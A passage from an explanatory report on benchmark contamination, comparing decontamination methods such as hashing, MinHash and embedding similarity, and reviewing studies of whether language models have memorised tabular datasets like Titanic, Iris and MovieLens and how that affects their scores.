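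This method would still miss the gym record, because one version gives the answer as 1 and the other as "yes". Leaving the answer out of the fingerprint would fix that, provided the software also treats 38.50 and 38.5 as the same number. Rounding or a change of units would still hide a match. A dropped column would too, because the *FlexTab* search compares only tables with the same number of columns. The labour force survey has 23 columns in the benchmark and apparently only eight or nine in T4, so such a search would not compare the two versions.

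False alarms arise when rows have few possible values. A table with ten yes-or-no columns can have 1,024 different rows. If column order is ignored, only the number of yeses matters, which leaves 11. Unrelated tables of this kind would share many rows.

### Overlapping text

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Developers often remove a training document that shares a long enough n-gram, such as one of 13 words, with a test question. The longest n-gram that the two gym records share is "The visits is 7. The", which has only five words.

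A check for long runs of shared words can miss even an unaltered copy. A record in the original CSV file might be "41,Leeds,7,38.50,1", while the benchmark puts words between the values, so the two have no long run in common. The check can also raise false alarms when many records share the same wording. If a survey's column names are entire questions, the records of two people who gave different answers can still share a run of 13 words.

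MinHash measures how much two documents overlap in total, so it doesn't need one long run. It estimates the Jaccard similarity:

J = n-grams in both documents / n-grams in either document.

Each gym record has 18 runs of three words, and six of these occur in both, so their Jaccard similarity is J = 6 / (18 + 18 − 6) = 0.2, below a typical cut-off of 0.8. The record of another member who also renewed, but whose other details were all different, would also have a similarity of 0.2 to the original. MinHash therefore can't distinguish this altered copy from an unrelated row of the same table.

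Calculating J for every pair of T4's 4 million tables would take about 8 trillion comparisons. MinHash avoids this by running each document's n-grams through many hash functions and keeping the smallest result from each. For any one function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest result is J. The software divides these results into b groups of r and compares two documents only if they agree on an entire group, which happens with probability

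1 − (1 − J^r)^b.

With 20 groups of five, two documents with a J of 0.8 almost always reach the comparison. The gym records have a 0.6% chance.

Whole files behave differently from single records. A CSV file gives its column names only once, so renaming them barely changes J, and MinHash should find the copy. Reordering the columns changes most of the n-grams. Reversing the rows, for example to put the newest prices first, has an effect between these two. If a table has seven columns and each cell counts as one word, five of every seven three-word runs lie within a row and survive the reversal. J is then 5/9, or about 0.56, still below the cut-off.

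*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that combines these methods. It removes exact copies by content hash and uses MinHash to find likely near-duplicates. It then counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other. The developers accept some false positives so that the pipeline can run quickly at large scale.

The last step depends on word order, so it would probably reject a match between a table and its reversed copy. It also works badly on records in sentence format. Turning the gym record into its copy takes nine substitutions in 20 words, so the two are 55% similar. An unrelated record with five columns would still be 50% similar to the gym record, because both texts contain "The" and "is" five times.

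### Names, values and meaning

Column-name matching compares only schemas. The gym table and its copy share two of five column names, "visits" and "renewed", so a method that requires all five to match misses the copy.

Dataset names are no more reliable. *ScoringBench* (2026) draws on several dataset collections and removes duplicates by name. It treats two datasets as the same if one name contains the other, if the names are at least 85% similar, or if they are known aliases. This catches "housing" and "californiahousing", but it would also match "housing" with "bostonhousing". "Diabetes" and the misspelling "diabities", which occurs in UniPredict, are only 82% similar, below the cutoff. Comparing names would not connect either of them to the Pima copy named "review".

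Value-based matching looks for rows that share the same values, whatever the columns are called. Once the software reads 38.50 and 38.5 as numbers, four of the gym record's five values match those in the copy, so a search that requires four matches would find it. This method can miss copies with rounded values, new units or a different date format.

Matching records on common values causes false alarms. Suppose one member in 50 is 41 years old, one in 20 lives in Leeds, one in 15 made seven visits and one in 10 pays 38.50. If these details are independent, one member in 150,000 matches on all four, so a million records would contain about seven accidental matches. A Bitcoin price with several decimal places is far less likely to recur by chance.

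Gorla and Puduppully relied mainly on this method in their search of T4, but they also searched for identifiers such as the names of Pokémon, the characters in a video game series. One benchmark task is to predict a Pokémon's type, such as fire or water. They searched T4 for the 98 test examples that Alpaca, a comparison model not trained on tables, had got wrong, and found all 98 with the correct type. They classify this as complete overlap, but a fan's list of Pokémon and their types would produce the same matches, so the matches alone don't show that someone copied the benchmark table.

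Embedding similarity compares approximate meaning. A model turns each text or table into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and software compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The embeddings in *FlexTab* do not depend on the order of rows and columns. Adding them to the row hashes raised the number of evaluation tables found in the training data from 8 to 25, so row hashing alone had found about a third of the known matches.

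The two gym records would probably have similar embeddings, but so might the records of two different members. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found that, for programming questions, only 60% to 85% of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were true duplicates.

Each method misses different copies, so some developers use several. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), a report on another prediction model for tables, describes a check that combines dataset identifiers, schemas, and hashes of rows and columns with a manual review of dataset descriptions. The review can catch copies that hashes miss. For example, the training list includes "BNG(breast-w)", a set of artificial records that imitate a well-known breast cancer dataset. These records may not match any original row, so only the name or description reveals the connection.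 That link would matter if the evaluation included the original dataset.

| Method | What it compares | What defeats it | What it flags wrongly | Altered gym record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content hashing | Whole tables | Any change | Almost nothing | Missed |
| Row hashing | Whole rows | Recoding, rounding, added or dropped columns | Rows with few possible values | Missed |
| n-gram overlap | Long runs of words | Reordered columns, a different text format | Records with long shared phrases | Missed |
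| MinHash | Share of short runs in common | Reordered columns or rows; in sentence format, also renamed columns | Records with the same schema and similar wording | Missed |
| Column-name matching | Schemas | Renamed or dropped columns | Tables with generic names | Missed |
| Value-based matching | Values within a row | Rounding, new units, new date formats | Records with common values | Found |
| Embedding similarity | Approximate meaning | Changes that the embedding model doesn't ignore | Different records on the same subject | Probably found |

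### The column-name check of T4

Gardner and colleagues searched T4 for their 329 evaluation datasets by comparing column names. Their "fuzzy" check flags a benchmark table if any training table has all of its column names. Their "strict" check also requires the two tables to have the same number of columns.

| Benchmark | Datasets | Flagged by the fuzzy check | Flagged by the strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
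| UniPredict | 169 | 50 (29.5%) | 39 (23%) |
| OpenML-CC18 | 72 | 23 (31.9%) | 13 (18.1%) |
| Grinsztajn | 45 | 16 (35.5%) | 4 (8.9%) |
| OpenML-CTR23 | 35 | 12 (34.2%) | 6 (17.1%) |
| AMLB | 8 | 1 (12.5%) | 0 |

In total, the fuzzy check flagged 102 datasets (31%) and the strict check 62 (19%). AMLB's tables contain long passages of text, so T4's filters probably removed most copies of them. The two checks differ most on Grinsztajn, where the fuzzy check flagged 16 tables and the strict check flagged only 4 of those. Grinsztajn includes some datasets, such as diamond prices, both with and without categorical columns. The original tables may therefore have extra columns, which only the fuzzy check allows.

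Gardner and colleagues compared schemas instead of rows because they worried that a model could learn a dataset's general patterns from rows outside the test set, as well as memorise test answers. A search for test rows alone would miss those other rows. The team didn't try to match columns with different names, which would have taken much more computation.

Because of that choice, the check misses a copy if even one column has been renamed. The T4 copy of the labour force survey contains all 753 answers but fails both checks because of column names such as "k618".

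Generic column names cause the opposite error, where different tables are flagged as copies. Share-price tables usually have columns such as Date, Open, High, Low, Close and Volume, so Ford's price history would match Tesla's. The strict check would also match them, because both tables have the same number of columns. Under the fuzzy check, a benchmark table with columns v1 to v5 matches any training table with columns v1 to v20. Gardner and colleagues inspected flagged tables by hand and found many false positives, but they note that it is hard to confirm whether two shuffled tables are the same.

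They call the fuzzy check conservative and conclude that at most a third of the benchmark tables may occur in T4. That is an upper limit only if every copy kept its column names. The check counts false matches and misses renamed copies, so the true share could be above or below 31%. These errors also make any comparison of scores between flagged and unflagged datasets less reliable, because each group probably includes some datasets that belong in the other.

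The table counts also differ, since the appendix describes a search of "all 1.55M tables in T4" but the main text puts T4 at 4 million. The smaller figure may be a mistake or refer to an earlier version of the corpus. If the search covered only 1.55 million of the 4 million tables, it had about a 39% chance of including a dataset that appears once and an 86% chance of including at least one copy of a dataset that appears four times.

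### Task leakage

No search for a benchmark's records can find task leakage, because the records aren't in the corpus. In the Peloton dataset, the model must name the day of the week of an exercise class. The leak consists of the 844 T4 rows that pair the test date 30 November 2021 with "Tuesday". Gorla and Puduppully found these rows in unrelated tables, including bus schedules, transit delay reports and a list of prayer times.

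Gorla and Puduppully count this as contamination because a model can recall the pair instead of working out the day. Tabula-8B scored 99.4% on the dataset, and they argue such a score may reflect memorised dates.

One could also reasonably call the pair ordinary knowledge. Anyone who knows that 1 January 2021 was a Friday can work out that 30 November, 333 days later, was a Tuesday, because 333 days is 47 weeks and four days. A model that knows the days of past dates has learned something true and useful outside the benchmark. Removing the 844 rows would probably achieve little, since Llama 3's pretraining data almost certainly included many other pages that give dates with their days of the week.

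The comparison models' results fit this second view. Alpaca+Q scored 94.2% on the Peloton dataset without training on T4, so T4 may account for only about five points of Tabula-8B's score. Alpaca, which lacks the extra training on quartile classification, scored 21.2%, the same as always guessing the most common day. Both models started from Llama 3, so Alpaca may have contained the same information about dates but been unable to use it in this format.

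These scores don't show whether the models recall dates or calculate them. A test on dates that rarely appear online, such as ordinary days in 1893, could help separate the two, because calculation works for any year.

The benchmark score is fair evidence that a model knows the calendar. But even if the model calculates every answer, the score is poor evidence that it can find patterns in an unfamiliar table, because the date column alone determines the day of the week.

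### Semantic duplicates

Text benchmarks have a similar problem when the training data includes a different question with the same solution. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. They call training on such items soft contamination.

Researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They covered a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the data from later training stages, about 260 GB in total. For each test question, they used embeddings to find the closest training items and had an AI model judge whether these were duplicates. A stronger model then rechecked the pairs that the first had marked as duplicates.

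Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate in the training data. So did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions. One MBPP task asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains a different function that does this. It is debatable whether this is contamination, because almost any large collection of Python code would contain such a function.

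Spiesberger and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds because the first judge missed some duplicates. In a sample of 190 pairs that they labelled by hand, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces cases in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. It also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. The second check should have removed many of these errors, but each problem had 100 pairs. If 1% of unrelated pairs passed both checks, and the errors were independent, about 63% of problems would have at least one false duplicate. This makes the CodeForces figure less certain. The MBPP figure is more reliable, because about 40% of the pairs sampled from the closest 0.1% were duplicates.

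Spiesberger and colleagues then applied published decontamination methods to the duplicate pairs they had found. The table shows the share each method would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-word overlap, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
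| MinHash with 13-word overlap | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These rates may understate how well the methods work on raw data, because Olmo 3's developers had already decontaminated the corpus and may have removed the easiest matches. Even so, nearly all the remaining duplicates would have survived every method.

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. They did this for MBPP, MuSR (whose questions include long murder mysteries) and ZebraLogic (a set of logic puzzles). The semantic duplicates were new versions written with an AI model's help, such as a different story built on the same mystery. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ranges where they tried several kinds of duplicate.

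| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Exact duplicates: seen half | Exact duplicates: unseen half | Semantic duplicates: seen half | Semantic duplicates: unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so recall of particular answers can't explain the gain. The model seems to have learned how to solve this type of puzzle. Fine-tuning on non-duplicate items with similar embeddings had little effect on MuSR or MBPP scores. A better teacher model led to larger gains, so part of the gain may come from the worked solutions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for the fine-tuning data.

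Spiesberger and colleagues call such a gain shallow if it doesn't extend to related benchmarks. Scores on a second set of detective stories stayed flat after the MuSR training, but Olmo 3 scored near chance on them throughout, so this is weak evidence that the gain was shallow. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like a real improvement in programming.

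The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret. Semantic duplicates had little effect or lowered the score, and Olmo 3's original training data already included at least 49.5% of the test set word for word. Olmo 3's developers have since corrected this.

In a further experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues used a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, of which only 500 (5%) were semantic duplicates of MuSR questions, four for each of 125 questions. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher on the other 125 questions than a version trained without the duplicates. Two Qwen models gained 9.9 and 11.4 points. Part of Olmo 3's advantage arose because the version without duplicates fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten.

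They call four duplicates per 10,000 examples the natural rate, but they estimated it from MBPP. Of the 0.1% of training items closest to a given MBPP task, about 40% were duplicates, which gives 0.4 × 0.001, or four in 10,000. They found no duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, and long mysteries are probably much rarer online than short Python functions. The experiment therefore shows what soft contamination could do at this rate, but not how much it has raised Olmo 3's actual MuSR score.

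## Have general language models memorised popular tables, and does it help them?

Researchers can search T4 because its makers released it. OpenAI has not published the training data of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so researchers have to prompt these models to check whether they trained on a particular table. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) devised four tests in which a model must reproduce parts of a table exactly. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) added newer datasets in a longer paper with the same main title and measured whether memorised tables raise scores.

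### Four memorisation tests

All four tests rely on the randomness in real data. No one could work out from general knowledge that a certain Titanic passenger had ticket number 347464, so a model that keeps supplying such details must have trained on them.

In the header test, the model receives the column names and opening rows of a file and has to continue it. One prompt describes the model as an autocomplete bot for tables and includes two other files with their continuations. It then gives the start of Adult, a table of census records used to predict income, and stops partway through an occupation, at "Handlers-cleane". A model that has memorised the file writes "rs", the rest of that row and the rows below it. Bordt and colleagues cut each file at four places near the top, kept the model's best attempt, and counted it as a pass if it reproduced at least one complete new row. A pass shows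 that the model has memorised the opening rows, but isn't evidence about the rest of the file.

The row completion test shows a model consecutive rows from a random place in a table and asks for the next one. One example uses Kaggle's Titanic table and ends with passenger 281, Frank Duane. The correct answer is the whole row for passenger 282, Nils Johan Goransson Olsson, including his age (28), ticket number and fare (7.8542). If the rows are hard to guess, repeated success shows that the model has memorised rows throughout the file. But some rows are easy to guess. GPT-4 completed a row of FICO, a table of credit records, that contains only −9 repeated and occurs many times in the file. The test also depends on row order, so a model that had memorised every row of a reshuffled copy could still give the wrong passenger.

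The feature completion test gives the model one record with one value missing. For Adult, this is "fnlwgt", a census weight that few people share. One prompt describes a 22-year-old divorced woman who works 35 hours a week, and the correct weight is 376277. Row order doesn't affect the test, so it suits datasets that circulate in many altered copies. The test needs a column of nearly unique values, which Iris lacks. It also can't show that the model has memorised the value it would have to predict in a benchmark, because the prompt already includes that value.

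The first token test uses the same prompt as row completion but checks only the first token of the reply. It doesn't work for the Titanic table, where each row starts with a passenger number that the model can get by counting. Each row of Diabetes, the Pima data that recurs in UniPredict, starts with the number of pregnancies. GPT-4 got this right 38% of the time, compared with 25% for the best statistical guess. The test could therefore detect memorisation too patchy to reproduce a whole row, but only by comparing the two rates over many rows.

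Bordt and colleagues regard a pass on any of the tests as definitive evidence that a model has memorised at least part of the table. A failure is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a model may have memorised a table but need a different prompt to reproduce it.

### Results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Both models reproduced the opening rows of every tested dataset that was public before 2021. The table below shows how often they also got random rows and missing values exactly right, in up to 250 attempts per dataset.

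| Dataset | Rows | Next row: GPT-3.5 | Next row: GPT-4 | Missing value: GPT-3.5 | Missing value: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 891 | 78% | 89% | 95% | 94% |
| Iris | 150 | 26% | 92% | – | – |
| Wine | 178 | 10% | 51% | 43% | 74% |
| Diabetes | 768 | 7% | 32% | 95% | 97% |
| Adult | 32,561 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| California Housing | 20,640 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |

GPT-4 could reproduce the entire Iris dataset from its first few lines. The tests found no sign of memorisation in six datasets that were newly released or assembled, unpublished, or available only after registration.

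GPT-4 filled in 97% of the missing values in Diabetes but produced the correct next row only 32% of the time. The next-row test is harder because the model must get nine values right instead of one. Differences in row order between copies may also have contributed to the gap, because they would affect only the next-row test.

Adult also has many copies online, but neither model reproduced any of its randomly chosen rows, so the number of copies can't be the only factor. Size may also matter, since a web page can easily show all of a small table like Iris but few pages would show all of Adult. The four tables that GPT-4 memorised all have fewer than 900 rows, while Adult and California Housing have more than 20,000.

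### Why opening rows are special

Bordt and colleagues suggest that opening rows appear in training data more often than other rows because analysts print them in notebooks that they then publish. A web search for a dataset's opening rows often finds such pages, while a search for random rows usually finds nothing. Nobody outside OpenAI can count the pages in the training data, so this remains a hypothesis, but it fits the results for Adult and California Housing.

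It also fits the results for models from other developers. Bordt and colleagues ran the header and row completion tests on five such models, including Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. Most models reproduced the opening rows of the popular tables, but Iris was usually the only table with evidence of memorised random rows.

Memorising a table's opening rows has little direct effect on a benchmark score. If a model has memorised the first ten rows of Adult and a benchmark tests it on 1,000 rows chosen at random, the test will include only 0.3 of the memorised rows on average. The header test is therefore good at showing that a dataset was in a model's training data, but it doesn't reliably measure how much this raised the model's score.

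### The effect on predictions

To measure that gain, Bordt and colleagues gave each model 20 solved examples from a table and asked it to predict the answer for another row. They compared the results with those of logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, two standard statistical methods, trained on all the rows outside the test set.

GPT-4 predicted who survived the Titanic with 98% accuracy, compared with 84% for tree-based models, 82% for GPT-3.5 and 79% for logistic regression. Bordt and colleagues attribute GPT-4's score to memorisation. GPT-4 did worse than the tree-based models on two datasets that showed no sign of memorisation. It scored 69% to their 80% on Spaceship Titanic, a fictional follow-up dataset that Kaggle released in 2022, and 81% to their 90% on unpublished records of pneumonia patients.

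This comparison is weak by itself, because some datasets are harder than others. The longer paper by Bordt and colleagues therefore compares four versions of the same table:

- The original version has the names and values in the file.
- The perturbed version changes digits by about 1%, so that a sepal length of 5.1 might become 5.2, and replaces identifiers such as passengers' names.
- The task version also renames the columns, recodes categories and rounds numbers, and its prompt no longer names the dataset.
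- The statistical version replaces column names with X1, X2 and so on, turns categories into numbers and rescales everything.

The changes barely affect the underlying problem. For the five popular datasets below, the accuracy of logistic regression varied by no more than a percentage point across the versions. GPT-4's accuracy, in per cent, varied much more:

| Dataset | Original | Perturbed | Task | Statistical | Logistic regression, original |
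|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 96 | 82 | 80 | 65 | 79 |
| Adult | 81 | 81 | 79 | 63 | 86 |
| Diabetes | 74 | 73 | 73 | 62 | 78 |
| Wine | 96 | 95 | 87 | 90 | 98 |
| Iris | 99 | 95 | 95 | 92 | 97 |
| Average | 89.2 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 74.4 | 87.6 |

The Titanic score is 96% here instead of 98%, perhaps because this experiment used a later version of GPT-4. By these figures, GPT-4 beat logistic regression on two of the five original tables, Titanic and Iris, although the paper's text gives the number as three. On the task versions, it was ahead only on Titanic, by one percentage point.

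Bordt and colleagues report that noise and reformatting lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points on the memorised datasets. This matches GPT-4's drop of 6.4 points from the original to the task version. GPT-3.5 dropped about 3 points. On four of the newer datasets, GPT-4 averaged 69.0% on the original version and 70.3% on the task version, so reformatting does not always lower accuracy.

Comparing scores on the original and perturbed tables is the best way to measure how much recognising a row helps, because both versions keep the column names and the dataset's name. GPT-4 scored an average of 4.0 points lower on the perturbed tables. Its score fell by 14 points on Titanic but by an average of only 1.5 on the other four tables. The evidence that memorised rows greatly improved GPT-4's predictions therefore comes mainly from one dataset.

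The Titanic dataset is also unusual because its rows name real people. Passenger lists and biographies online give the fate of many of them, so GPT-4 could have known that a particular person survived without using Kaggle's table. That would be task leakage. The row completion test shows that GPT-4 had also memorised the table, but we can't tell from the 98% which source GPT-4 used.

Memorising a table doesn't always help. GPT-3.5 filled in 95% of the missing passenger names in the Titanic table, slightly more than GPT-4, but its accuracy on the original table was only 81%. On Diabetes, GPT-4 supplied 97% of the missing values but predicted the outcome correctly for 74% of the patients, fewer than logistic regression. In Magar and Schwartz's terms, these are cases of memorisation without exploitation.

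The wording of the prompt may be part of the reason. The Diabetes prompt tells the model to act as a statistician and a doctor and to give its best prediction for each patient. A prompt that instead asked what the file records might have produced a higher score from the same memory.

### Memory of rows and knowledge of a subject

Bordt and colleagues distinguish three things a model can take from a dataset. It may have learned facts about the dataset, such as its column names, or patterns in the data, for example that people with more education tend to earn more. It may also have memorised particular rows, in more detail than the patterns could explain.

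To see the difference, they asked the models to make up records. None of GPT-3.5's records for Adult was an exact copy of a real one, but on average each matched its closest real record in 13.3 of 15 columns. This need not mean partial copying, because many people in the census have similar records. Real records match their closest neighbour in 12.7 columns on average. For Diabetes, more than half of each model's records were exact copies. About a tenth of GPT-4's records for Adult and California Housing were also copies, mostly of the first ten rows.

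The statistical version, which removes names and familiar units, shows how much the models rely on them. GPT-4's average on the four newer datasets fell from 70.3% to 54.8% in this version, a larger loss than on the popular tables. GPT-4 could not reproduce rows from the newer datasets, so most of that loss probably came from being unable to apply general knowledge. For example, a model can't use what it knows about education and income if the education column is named "X4".

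Researchers built ACS Income to resemble Adult, and Bordt and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a version with census data from 2022. GPT-4 scored 78%, two points behind logistic regression, while on Adult it was five points behind. A model that knows something about jobs and pay would therefore be expected to score respectably on Adult, whether or not its training data contained copies of the dataset.

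Bordt and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on artificial problems with nothing to recognise. It did about as well as logistic regression when given two columns of random numbers and 20 solved examples, but fell behind as the number of columns grew. They conclude that most of its success on unfamiliar real tables comes from knowledge of the world.

Part of GPT-4's 6-point loss could come from unfamiliar names and rounding. Llama 3.1 70B and Google's Gemma 2 27B each lost about 3 points on the popular tables between the original and task versions, although neither seems to have memorised many whole tables. Llama also lost 6 points on FICO, a table from which none of the models reproduced memorised rows.

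### Multiple-choice tests

A model might recognise a record that it can't write out. *Evaluating Latent Knowledge of Public Tabular Datasets in Large Language Models* (Silvestri et al., 2025) therefore uses multiple-choice questions. In the completion task, the model is given a record with about 20% of its columns hidden and must choose the true values from five options. In the existence task, it must pick the real record from five full records, four of which have some altered values. Random guessing gives 20% on either task. Each version of a dataset has 200 questions per task, mostly about records with rare combinations of values.

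The tests covered six models from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and used nine datasets. Eight of the datasets are public, including Titanic, Adult, Iris, the Pima data and a table of credit-card customers. The ninth is an artificial dataset that no model could have seen.

Besides random guessing, they used two baselines that know only how common each value is. Both give an option o the score

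S(o) = Σ log p(v | c),

where p(v | c) is the share of entries in column c that have the value v, with a small adjustment for rare values. The deterministic baseline picks the highest-scoring option. The stochastic baseline picks at random but favours options with higher scores.

Silvestri and colleagues also altered the datasets. One version resamples each column separately, so its rows no longer describe real cases. Another removes meaningful names, replacing "age" with "f1" and categories with codes, but keeps the numerical values. Its prompt doesn't identify the dataset. The table gives percentage accuracy on the completion task.

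| Dataset | Llama 70B: real | Llama 70B: resampled | Llama 70B: names removed | Qwen 32B: real | Qwen 32B: resampled | Qwen 32B: names removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 72 | 57 | 19 | 71 | 55 | 12 |
| Titanic | 57 | 54 | 28 | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| Iris | 53 | 25 | 17 | 47 | 32 | 20 |
| Credit | 39 | 23 | 68 | 81 | 37 | 53 |
| Diabetes | 18 | 18 | 42 | 23 | 20 | 22 |
| Artificial | 18 | 20 | 13 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

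Silvestri and colleagues count a dataset as contaminated for a model if the model does significantly better than random guessing on the real version. By this rule, Adult and Titanic are contaminated for all six models, Credit for five and Iris for four. The other five datasets don't count as contaminated for any model. They stress, though, that their method can't prove the absence of contamination.

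The rule seems too generous, because some of the questions can be answered with common sense. In one question from the Adult dataset, a man with a professional degree works 67 hours a week and earns more than $50,000. The model must choose his occupation, age and capital loss. Three of the five options describe him as a farm or fishery worker, and one describes him as an 82-year-old clerk. The remaining option, a 39-year-old professional, is the obvious choice even for someone who has never seen the dataset.

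Llama 70B scored 57% on the resampled version of Adult, where memorised records are of no use, and none of the six models did significantly better than the two baselines on the real Adult data. Knowing which values are common could therefore account for much of the models' success on Adult. The evidence of memorisation is stronger for Titanic and Iris, where most of the models beat at least one of the baselines.

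General knowledge can still narrow the options in a question about Iris. The choices for the sepal length of a setosa flower are 5.0, 5.1, 6.1, 6.8 and 7.0 centimetres. Anyone who knows that setosa has short sepals can rule out the three largest values and has a 50% chance of guessing the right one, 5.1.

The existence task is harder, but some of its questions also reveal the answer. In one, all five records describe someone with a bachelor's degree, which Adult codes as 13, but only one record has that code. A model that knows the coding can pick that record without having memorised it.

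Removing the names reduced accuracy to about chance on Adult and Iris, and sharply on Titanic. All the Iris measurements were unchanged, so a model that had memorised the rows as strings of numbers might still have completed them. The models' knowledge of Iris therefore seems to depend on the names. But hiding the names also prevents a model from using ordinary knowledge about flowers or incomes, so the drop in accuracy does not distinguish that knowledge from memory of the dataset.

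The results for Credit are different, and Llama 70B even did better without the names. The table contains several months of bills for each customer, and a model can probably estimate a hidden bill from the others. An earlier version of the paper suggests that the models used statistical regularities of this kind.

In that earlier version, all the models failed the existence task, and the paper concludes that they remember the meaning of a dataset but not its records. In the latest version, larger models do better than chance on some existence questions. Silvestri and colleagues now argue that contamination matters even when it doesn't raise a score, because a benchmark is supposed to consist of unseen examples. They did not measure the effect of contamination on scores, and their questions never hide the column that a benchmark would ask a model to predict.

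They also ran the tests by Bordt and colleagues on these models. Qwen 32B completed 182 of 250 rows from Iris, while Llama 8B completed only 5. Tabula-8B started from an 8B Llama model, so it probably began with little word-for-word memory of whole tables, although the tests could have missed some memorisation.

### MovieLens

MovieLens-1M is a collection of about a million film ratings by 6,040 people, and researchers often use it to test recommendation systems. It has separate files for films, users and ratings. In *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025) tested whether nine models could reproduce each file. For films, they prompted the model to act as the dataset, showed it some solved examples, and gave it a film's identification number. The model had to reply with the exact title. The numbers are arbitrary, so a correct match is good evidence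 that the model was trained on the dataset and not just on other text about films.

| Model | Film titles | User profiles | Ratings file: next film |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.76% | 16.52% | 9.37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.47% | 17.38% | 8.92% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.09% | 15.30% | 8.32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71% | 13.59% | 3.82% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.93% | 10.98% | 6.49% |

The last column matters most for benchmarks, because recommendation tests measure how well a model predicts which films a user will choose, not whether it can recall titles. That column's figures are also the most doubtful. It would be odd for a model with a billion parameters to have memorised 11% of the user profiles, including postcodes, but only 2% of the titles.

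Later work found far lower figures for users and ratings. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a test in which a model saw all but the last of a user's choices and had to supply the missing one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded about 0.03% of the time, Mistral 0.18%, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, 0.22%. In *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026), Colacicco, Guida and colleagues had a language model write and refine the prompts instead of doing so by hand. With these prompts, Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters reproduced fewer than 0.1% of the user profiles and ratings.

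For films, by contrast, the new prompts raised the share that the 3-billion-parameter model reproduced from 2.68% to as much as 26%. Failing to extract data with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorised it.

Colacicco and colleagues also looked for signs of recognition in the smaller model's internal activity. A simple classifier could tell real film titles from invented ones, such as "Storymanji", with at least 92% accuracy, but was close to chance for users and ratings. They point out that the model might only know which titles sound genuine, so this result doesn't show that it had memorised MovieLens.

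Di Palma and colleagues report that models that have memorised more of MovieLens also make better recommendations. Larger models tend to know more about films in general, so this doesn't show that memorisation is the cause. If the lower figures for users' choices are right, few of the models' correct recommendations can come from memorised answers.

None of these studies tests the strongest models of 2026; the newest model they include is GPT-OSS 120B, from August 2025. *On the Memorization Behavior of LLMs in Generative Recommendation* (2026) relies on earlier work for what models know about MovieLens from pretraining, and its own experiments are on fine-tuning. Larger models usually reproduced more in the tests above, so current models may have memorised more tables than GPT-4 did, but they may have memorised fewer if their developers have become better at removing repeated data.

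## How do scores change as the number of copies rises?

Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of the benchmark questions that occur in its training corpus and 60% of the others. The copies may have caused the difference, or the questions people repeat online may be easier. Searching an existing corpus can't distinguish between these explanations.

Researchers can isolate the effect of the number of copies by planting test questions in a corpus. They choose at random which questions to include and how often, train a model from scratch, and compare its accuracy on the planted and omitted questions. Apart from chance, the two groups differ only in the number of copies. If the model goes through the corpus once, ten copies mean exactly ten exposures.

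Giving different questions different numbers of copies in this way requires only one model, but it works only if copies of one question don't help the model answer another. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, found near-duplicates in all seven benchmarks they used. One benchmark has two questions about how to close a cabinet, with the answers "push the door shut" and "shut the door". After they removed such pairs, a heavily contaminated model scored 42.2% on questions it had never seen, almost the same as the 41.9% of a clean model.

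In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used a test called ELLie, which has groups of questions that share a sentence. They planted some questions from a group in the training data and left out others. The contaminated models scored above 50% on the omitted questions, while clean models scored close to zero. The team concluded that ELLie was of no use for measuring the effect of copies.

Researchers can instead train a separate model for each number of copies of the whole test set. This avoids the problem but takes much more compute, so the models are usually smaller.

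Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, ran an early experiment of this kind with models of 124 million parameters. Adding one copy of a reading test to the training data raised the score on that test from 9.1 to 9.8 when the copy left out the answers, and to 11.5 when it included them. With more copies, scores on three of four benchmarks rose at first but fell after about ten copies, sometimes to below the starting point. In most later experiments with far more copies, scores kept rising until they neared 100%.

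### A hundred replicas of a mathematics test

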